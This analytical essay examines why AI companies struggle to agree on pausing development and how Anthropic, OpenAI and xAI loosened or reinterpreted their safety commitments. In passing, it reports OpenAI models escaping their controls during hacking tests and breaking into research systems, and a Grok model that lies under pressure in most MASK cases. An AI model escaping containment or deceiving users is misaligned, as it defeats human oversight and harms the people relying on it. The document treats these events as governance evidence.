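At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh try to explain why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

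In the model, two firms each develop a technology, and as long as either continues, a disaster may destroy both. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, but the danger passes only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

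If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and is still exposed to the disaster. Each firm would therefore rather stop second. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative example, a disaster would come after one period of racing on average. Racing until it comes can still be self-sustaining if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If they notice quickly enough, they do stop, though perhaps somewhat late.

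That calculation assumes that each firm trusts the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh then allowed for the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. If news takes two periods on average, their formulas give these results:

| Each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race until disaster |
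| Above about 17% | Two willing firms usually stop |

If the estimate is 50 per cent, two willing firms have at most about a 4 per cent chance of racing until disaster. The firms need so little trust only because racing is nearly hopeless on these figures, and they would need more trust if disaster were less likely.

Better observation can make it harder for rival firms to stop together. Suppose each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of whether the rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the firms may be able to stop together, because waiting for the news is too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting is safer, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, going first is worthwhile because a willing rival will respond quickly. Inspectors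 who made AI companies somewhat more visible to one another could therefore, in principle, make a joint pause harder to reach unless they worked fast.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that has stopped can never restart. They justify this by arguing that teams and infrastructure are hard to rebuild, and they leave firms that can restart for later work. But a company that promises to pause usually keeps its staff and computers, and could resume within weeks. Its rivals would then have to judge both whether it had stopped and whether it was likely to stay stopped.

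## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind (Anthropic, 2023). In February 2026, before a long pause looked likely, Anthropic replaced this promise with a much narrower one.

### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

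The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model might directly cause, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

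Anthropic committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to meet these requirements. It set out a procedure:

1. Test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind it grows fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's protections against theft are ready, switch them on and continue.
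3. If they are not ready, pause training and work out how dangerous the model is.
4. If the warning was a false alarm, design better tests, update the policy and continue.
5. If the model is close to the next level, do not resume until the protections are in place.
6. If it has already passed that level, lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decide whether to delete them.

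Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the requirements for level 3 to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' advanced models, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

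From the start, Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company. The board had to publish any change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level, but it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would then consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

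An ordinary competitor that cut corners would not meet that description, so the exception Anthropic had given itself for emergencies was very narrow. Anthropic had also given itself very broad power to rewrite the policy.

### How Anthropic and its staff described the promise

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it was adopting its own "unilaterally". It called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It hoped that other developers would follow, so that companies would compete to solve safety problems.

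Anthropic used equally firm language a year later, when the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

Some employees made stronger claims in conversation. One critic says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as the ropes bound Ulysses to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

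Those conversations grew out of an older dispute. The critic believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, the state of the art in AI capabilities, and had then advanced it. Many employees denied that Anthropic had broken any such promise. Another critic says that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave early investors a similar assurance. The 2023 policy contains no such assurance. Anthropic wrote in it that the aim was to make the use of more capable models safe, not to prohibit them. The first critic says employees contrasted any vague remarks about the frontier with the scaling policy, which they regarded as the explicit promise. The later revision of the policy therefore disappointed people who had accepted it as more reliable than such remarks.

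### The terms loosen

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities from some tests. It judged that these lapses had created at most minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security requirements for level 3 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the weights. Later that month it switched on the level 3 protections for the first time.

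Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also contained an escape clause, a term that lets a company stop complying, usually because a rival does not comply. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, its own contribution to the danger would be small, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would openly acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to act.

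By May 2025, a rival's dangerous model could excuse Anthropic from its promise to pause, which it could not in 2023. But this exception applied only in circumstances that Anthropic had described in advance, and it required the company to warn the public. Outside those circumstances, Anthropic still promised to pause training if it could not secure a model properly.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
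|---|---|---|---|
| **Protections are not ready** | Pause training or delay release | Use equally strong interim measures, or stop | No general duty to stop |
| **A rival is less careful** | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards, with a public warning | No duty to stop unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| **Who can change the policy** | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same | The same |

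### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards that Anthropic had once made a condition of its own progress became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

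Anthropic kept the level 3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and its rule against using contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

The main additions were a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. In the roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals and grades its own progress, though it does not consider the goals hard commitments. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them, with outside review in some cases. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because rivals would pose much of that risk anyway, it must explain how it compared itself with them and what it did to seek regulation.

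A duty to delay survives for "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 reserved this term for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The duty depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
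| Every competitor that has or will soon have one can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No |
| The evidence is unclear | No |

The first two rows describe a conditional commitment, because Anthropic named in advance the circumstances that would release it from the promise. They cover cases where a company loses least by delaying, because it is either well ahead or competing only with careful rivals. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

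These conditions are also much harder for outsiders to check than whether a river has flooded. Anthropic's duty to delay while it is ahead ends once it no longer believes its lead is significant, and it may base this belief on private information about rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in and would have to rely on its judgement.

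Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause and was only stating this more clearly. A company is free to pause without a policy, and a promise to consider pausing leaves the decision for later, so the addition openly keeps pausing as an option.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It kept the same duties to delay but changed the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been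 far slower without AI. Anthropic said it had found this threshold difficult to define. There may be good reasons for each change, but the threshold determines when the duty to delay begins, so every new definition can move that date.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the whole industry would be able to see that AI had become more dangerous when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds. Instead, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

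Governments had acted slowly too. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussions of safety in the United States had made little progress.

Its other reason was that the higher levels of protection might be impossible for any company to provide alone. The RAND Corporation had described a security standard that could stop the most capable state attackers, and had judged it "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

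The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weak reason for removing the duty to pause. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold is an argument against pausing only if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place and a pause would not persuade anyone else to stop.

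Anthropic says it knew from the beginning that it would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. Yet in May 2025 it still described the required safeguards as achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning". It had therefore expected the difficulty, though it may not have expected to lack outside help.

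### Karnofsky's case against binding commitments

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Critics pointed to his financial interest in the company through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. That interest is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but whether they are sound does not depend on his motives.

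He argues that a rigid commitment helps only if its author has predicted the future well. If the prediction is wrong, people have to spend effort on the wrong thing or satisfy the letter of a rule that no longer makes sense. Because AI changes quickly, he thinks good commitments are harder to write than he once believed.

Karnofsky bases this partly on Anthropic's experience. The company's goal of making its models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons was ambitious but achievable, and he believes the policy made many departments cooperate on work that would otherwise have stalled. But the next level seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, which the company's leaders thought their models might need within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that the effect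 would be similar. Staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive.

Karnofsky also describes how the promise affected Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause, perhaps at enormous expense. He felt strong pressure to find that models were below those thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he did not want its risk assessments to have such costly consequences.

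This is a serious objection to letting any company judge its own compliance, because the more a company would lose by keeping a promise, the more reason it has to overlook that the promise applies. But it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the promise. Anthropic could have let outside evaluators decide whether a model had reached the point that required a pause.

Finally, Karnofsky thinks that a lone pause would do little good in present conditions. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and if Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, it would look alarmist and have less influence later. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in some circumstances, but he is not confident that anyone could describe them well enough in advance to promise one. He doubts that any leading AI company would slow down significantly just because such a policy required it, so he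 thinks little is lost by admitting this.

Karnofsky's explanation differs from the official one. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it made the change because of a "collective action problem", in effect a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If that is right, the natural response is a conditional promise that rivals can check, such as an offer to stop when they stop. In January 2026 Amodei had said he would favour slowing down on those terms. Karnofsky does not see the race as this kind of coordination problem, because he thinks some companies would continue whatever Anthropic offered. He expects the remaining promises about competitors to do little good or harm, and sees them mainly as a statement of intentions.

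### The critics' case

Critics had expected, and accepted, that Anthropic would adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, and Anthropic had itself predicted mostly incremental changes. But they had not expected it to remove the duty to pause, which many of them considered the main point of the policy. They argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its rivals did, it could have written that in 2023. Some said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

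The critics also objected to the form of the promise. Anthropic had stated when it would pause, but the people who would have to pause could change the statement whenever they thought pausing was a bad idea. The critics argued that, in practice, the company would pause only if its leaders still wanted to when the time came, so it should have described the policy as its current intention. If Ruth had promised to help Tom with his harvest "subject to revision by Ruth", he would have been unwise to help her first.

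Another critic compared the revision to a nuclear power's decision not to retaliate once an attack has begun, because retaliation would then do only harm. The threat of retaliation was meant to prevent the attack. Similarly, he argued, a credible promise to pause might have kept the race from becoming so intense that pausing looked pointless.

This is Kavka's problem of deterrence in a commercial setting, except that retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause may benefit a rival by removing a competitor. A promise to go slower can still slow a race, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but not if the rival would race anyway. So the critic's argument depends on whether Anthropic's main rivals would slow down if they trusted Anthropic to slow down, and Karnofsky and the official explanation differ on the same question.

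### The replies

Karnofsky replies that escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. METR's 2023 introduction to such policies recommended some flexibility for a company whose less cautious rivals pressed ahead. The company should first try all other remedies, such as campaigning for regulation. If it then carried on, it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Karnofsky had proposed a similar clause himself. He says he hoped such policies would lead to regulation and never expected them to produce a long voluntary pause.

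This is a good defence of Karnofsky's consistency, and the critic who had spoken to so many employees accepted that Karnofsky had been clear with him. It is a weaker defence of Anthropic. In 2023 the company did not adopt METR's suggestion in that form, since its own exception was for rogue states and imminent catastrophe. By May 2025 Anthropic had a broader escape clause, but it did not invoke that clause in February 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while less careful ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic instead used its power to rewrite the policy, and so avoided the public warning that the clause required.

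Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the clause. He decided against it partly because staff would meanwhile have had to follow two incompatible plans, and partly because he thought a rule that a company abandons at the last moment sets a worse example than one it revises early and explains. He accepts that the policy gave people the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also thinks the claim that people relied on it is probably partly true, though he was surprised to have seen so few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

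He rejects the idea that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, because the revision took a year of hard work. The earlier versions also affected what the company did, and he thinks its defences against misuse would be much weaker without them. So the critics go too far if they mean that a revisable promise commits its maker to nothing. Breaking such a promise is public and embarrassing, and the wish to avoid that is often enough to get a difficult job done. The promise offers much less protection when keeping it might mean pausing for years, because a company may well prefer a year of argument and some embarrassment to such a long pause.

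### What the promise brought, and what the change cost

The best-documented benefit is influence. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that the ideas behind these policies helped shape early laws. METR was also promoting this approach and the British government was encouraging it, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. But being the first company to publish such a policy probably gave it more influence in discussions of the approach.

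The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. Critics say that the promise influenced people's careers, and Anthropic's employees used it to defend the company, but nobody has published figures on how many people joined because of it. The evidence of an effect on customers is weaker still. For example, the accounting firm KPMG has agreed to make Claude available to more than 276,000 employees, but it may have done so entirely because of the product's quality.

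The harm done by the revision is just as hard to measure. Anthropic lost some trust among people who follow AI safety closely, including some who had defended the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The researchers welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

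Anthropic may find it harder to convince people the next time it needs them to believe it. It now says it will delay while it is ahead, but people who hear this know that it withdrew a broader promise when keeping it began to look like a very large sacrifice. This matters most if a joint slowdown ever becomes possible, because rivals would then have to decide whether to rely on Anthropic's word.

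### Which stance fits the record

In 2023 Anthropic could have been feigning commitment, keeping its options open, committing conditionally, or making a sincere commitment that it later abandoned. Each possibility would leave different evidence.

| Stance in 2023 | Evidence that would support it | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| **Feigning** | Plans from the time to drop the pause before it became costly | No sign of such plans, and real work on level 3 |
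| **Kept option** | Leaders who intended to decide about a pause only when it came due | A broad power of revision, and later accounts that fit |
| **Conditional commitment** | Terms of release in the original policy, and events that met them | Narrow terms that events did not meet |
| **Sincere commitment, later abandoned** | Serious preparation for a pause, then a change of mind for new reasons | Firm wording, staff who believed it, and some disappointed hopes |

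Feigning has the least support. Anthropic built the level 3 protections, reported its own small lapses and announced the main change openly. However, it says it could provide those protections at reasonable cost, so a company that meant to defect only when the stakes were high, like the enemy in Joel Sobel's model, would have built them too. The level 3 work is therefore only slight evidence against feigning.

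The idea of a conditional commitment does not explain what happened in February 2026, because Anthropic did not claim that events had released it from its promise. The idea fits the surviving terms on delay much better than it fits the original promise.

It is harder to tell whether the promise was a kept option or a sincere commitment that Anthropic later abandoned. One employee has said that companies are unlikely to pause because of such a policy unless they would have wanted to pause anyway, which is close to a definition of a kept option. Karnofsky's account also suggests a kept option. But both accounts are retrospective, and Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic in 2023, so neither establishes what Anthropic's leaders intended when they adopted the policy. They may have fully intended to keep the promise and changed their minds when governments failed to help.

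People within a company can also differ in their commitment to a policy. The employees who compared this one to the ropes on Ulysses may have been sincere, while the people with the power to change it may never have decided what they would do. If so, listeners heard an honest description of a commitment from employees who could not make it on the company's behalf.

Karnofsky began to argue for the revision in February 2025, the year before Anthropic adopted it. In May 2025 the company published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a public commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic may still have expected to keep that promise, since the change was still only under debate. But anyone who relied on the published text that year could not have known that a senior adviser wanted to remove its central duty.

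The public evidence best fits the view that Anthropic as a whole kept the option of dropping its promise. Its leaders could release themselves from the promise, and they reconsidered it as they saw more clearly what they would lose by keeping it. Board papers from 2023 could change that judgement, especially if they showed that the directors had discussed and accepted the prospect of a long pause while a less careful rival continued. The company's financial plans could also change it. Anthropic had promised to prepare for a pause, and a company that meant to keep its word would have worked out how long it could survive one and warned its investors.

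## Safety promises with exits at OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic got out of its promise to pause by publicly rewriting its policy. A company can also get out of a safety promise without changing it, if the wording is loose or the company gets to decide when the promise applies. This is true of several promises by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models.

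### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power. The announcement also advertised jobs. A researcher who joined because of the pledge had to start work and hope that OpenAI would then provide the computing power, much as Tom helps Ruth before she helps him.

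Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said it had a much smaller share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

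OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, did reply to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes, mainly by testing the models it was developing. The reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the missing compute.

It is surprisingly hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the pledge could mean any of these:

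| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Owed in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 17 |

On the last reading, OpenAI would not be in breach until July 2027. Waiting would also make the promise easier to keep, because the amount was fixed in 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 17 units would be about 2 per cent of what it had in the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team, and expected other teams to contribute, so it could in principle count their work towards the promise.

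These readings might protect OpenAI in a legal argument, but they are a poor explanation of what happened. A company that planned to deliver most of the compute later would have had little reason to turn down modest requests in the first year, or to break up the team it had called its chief research bet.

The people who knew most about the shortfall also had a reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this term and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never enforced it. But the threat alone could discourage people from speaking, which would make the shortfall less likely to be discovered. In the earlier example of a company with a reputation to lose, a lower chance of discovery made it profitable to defect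 sooner.

### Promises that depend on a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI feared that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

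OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but it is doubtful whether the company still stands by its promise to step aside. That April, Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's guiding principles in *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and noted that Altman no longer mentioned stepping aside. Altman did not withdraw the charter. He wrote, much more vaguely, that OpenAI would probably need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but did not explain why he left out stepping aside.

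Even in 2018, the promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, was careful and was ahead. A company in a close race can nearly always find a reason to say that a rival fails one of these conditions.

A different clause covers careless rivals. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises not to release models with certain dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it has to meet three conditions:

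- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a sentence in OpenAI's announcement stating that the company "may adjust our requirements" in such a case. The next sentence lists conditions that make the clause much stricter than it sounds on its own. They require a public admission, as Anthropic's escape clause of May 2025 did, and also set a lower limit.

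However, that limit depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on some scale and a careless rival's score 40. The last condition would allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards to 41, and any other company with the same clause could do the same. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge only its own contribution, and several small contributions can add up to a large one.

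Together, the charter and the clause resemble the policy of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who cooperates with cooperators and protects herself against cheats. But the promise to a careful rival, which might end OpenAI's part in the race, is missing from its current principles. The framework OpenAI linked to in September 2026 still included the permission to respond to a careless rival.

### The first model rated Critical

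OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

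OpenAI's safety promises were tested in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a new model, Astra. It paused the Astra activities that did not meet stricter security rules and continued the rest.

By then OpenAI had already had a serious accident. During internal tests of their hacking skills, other OpenAI models had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident. Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest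 planned training run was still on hold and that the new security work had caused great cost and delay.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how one reads "halt". Development of Astra slowed but never stopped completely. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it settled on the rating, so the duty to halt had already ended. But it described those safeguards in announcements, and the framework it linked to was still the 2025 version, without the promised update.

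OpenAI accepted a costly delay and did not appeal to the clause about careless rivals in any of these three announcements. This is some evidence that the framework affects its behaviour. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI also had a good selfish reason to stop, as its models had just broken into its own systems. The delay also lasted only weeks, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI would act if the framework called for a year-long pause.

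The framework also depends on the people who apply it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board of directors can reverse it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

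### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI published a risk policy with a numerical limit, which should be harder to evade than a word like "halt". The limit was based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies when a prompt gives it a reason to. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time. A week after publishing the policy, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent.

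xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this, because a test built around conversation may be a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves. But a programmer also relies on such a tool to report honestly whether its code works, and Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater when a model acts by itself. Above all, the exception came too late. xAI must have been close to releasing the model when it published the limit, and could have written the exception then.

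Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can shift a score by about three percentage points either way, so this result hardly differs from a failure. A limit of 50 per cent is also very generous, since people would not call a colleague honest if he lied nearly half the times he was tempted.

Other companies have found similar exceptions. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for hacking. Gallagher reports that the release did not clearly meet the standard in OpenAI's framework for protection against misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The framework gives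 this reading a little support because its description of the risk mentions such independence, but the requirement beside that description does not.

Google had promised new safety tests whenever an update made a model materially more capable. Its Deep Think mode then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, while the model that Google said it was running on had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first said that the old tests still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided whether its own rule covered it.

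### What a breach reveals about intention

A broken promise makes it less likely that a company was sincere, but does little to show whether it feigned its commitment or kept its options open. Suppose outsiders consider all three equally likely. When the promise becomes expensive to keep, a company that feigned its commitment breaks it 80 per cent of the time, and one that kept its options open breaks it 60 per cent of the time. A sincere company breaks it 20 per cent of the time, because its leaders or circumstances change. After a breach, the chance that the company was sincere falls from 33 to 12.5 per cent. The chance that it was feigning rises to 50 per cent, and the chance that it had kept its options open rises to 37.5 per cent.

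The timing of the breach can help show whether OpenAI meant its pledge. Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its compute. On this account, OpenAI may have meant the pledge in July and then lost the person who would have made the company keep it. Another source said the problems existed from the start. If so, the people who controlled the chips had probably never accepted the pledge.

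An individual's sincere promise lapses only if she changes her mind, but a company's can also lapse because the person who meant it has left.

xAI broke its limit so quickly that a sincere change of mind is hard to believe. Deliberate deceit doesn't fit well either, because a skilled feigner would not publish a limit that its next release was going to exceed by more than 20 points. The simplest explanation may be that nobody at xAI had the job of comparing the limit with the release schedule. For someone deciding whether to rely on xAI's next promise, carelessness of this kind is about as bad as deceit. It does suggest a different remedy, since a careless company could improve by giving someone the authority to stop a release.

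### Grading the companies

Single cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare companies by one standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine of them on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in these areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

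| Company | Average | Overall grade | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |

The index measures safety practice overall, of which keeping promises is only one part. Anthropic ranked first even though the institute urged it to reverse its retreat from its promise to pause. A count of kept and broken promises would have a worse flaw, because companies could do well by promising nothing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no published safety framework and got an F on the index, could have a perfect record on such a count.

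Any count of kept promises also depends on how it treats promises with exits. OpenAI has done well if a promise counts as kept until somebody proves a breach, since its 2023 pledge arguably runs until 2027 and no rival has been declared close enough to AGI to trigger the charter. But if the company must have delivered something it would rather not have given, OpenAI can point to little besides the delays to Astra.

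The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached limit to a decision about release, which supports the explanation that xAI was careless. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause alone if their models came close to a danger line, and that some cited their competitors. By mid-2026 OpenAI's leaders had joined those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in saying they could support a pause if the other main developers stopped too, on terms everyone could check, but no company offered to go first. Two of Gauthier's constrained maximizers can get stuck in the same way, each waiting for the other.

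### An offer of common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI tried to get past this point. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a measure that developers could use to pace themselves together. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

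exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would temporarily bar all developers from going below a certain level.

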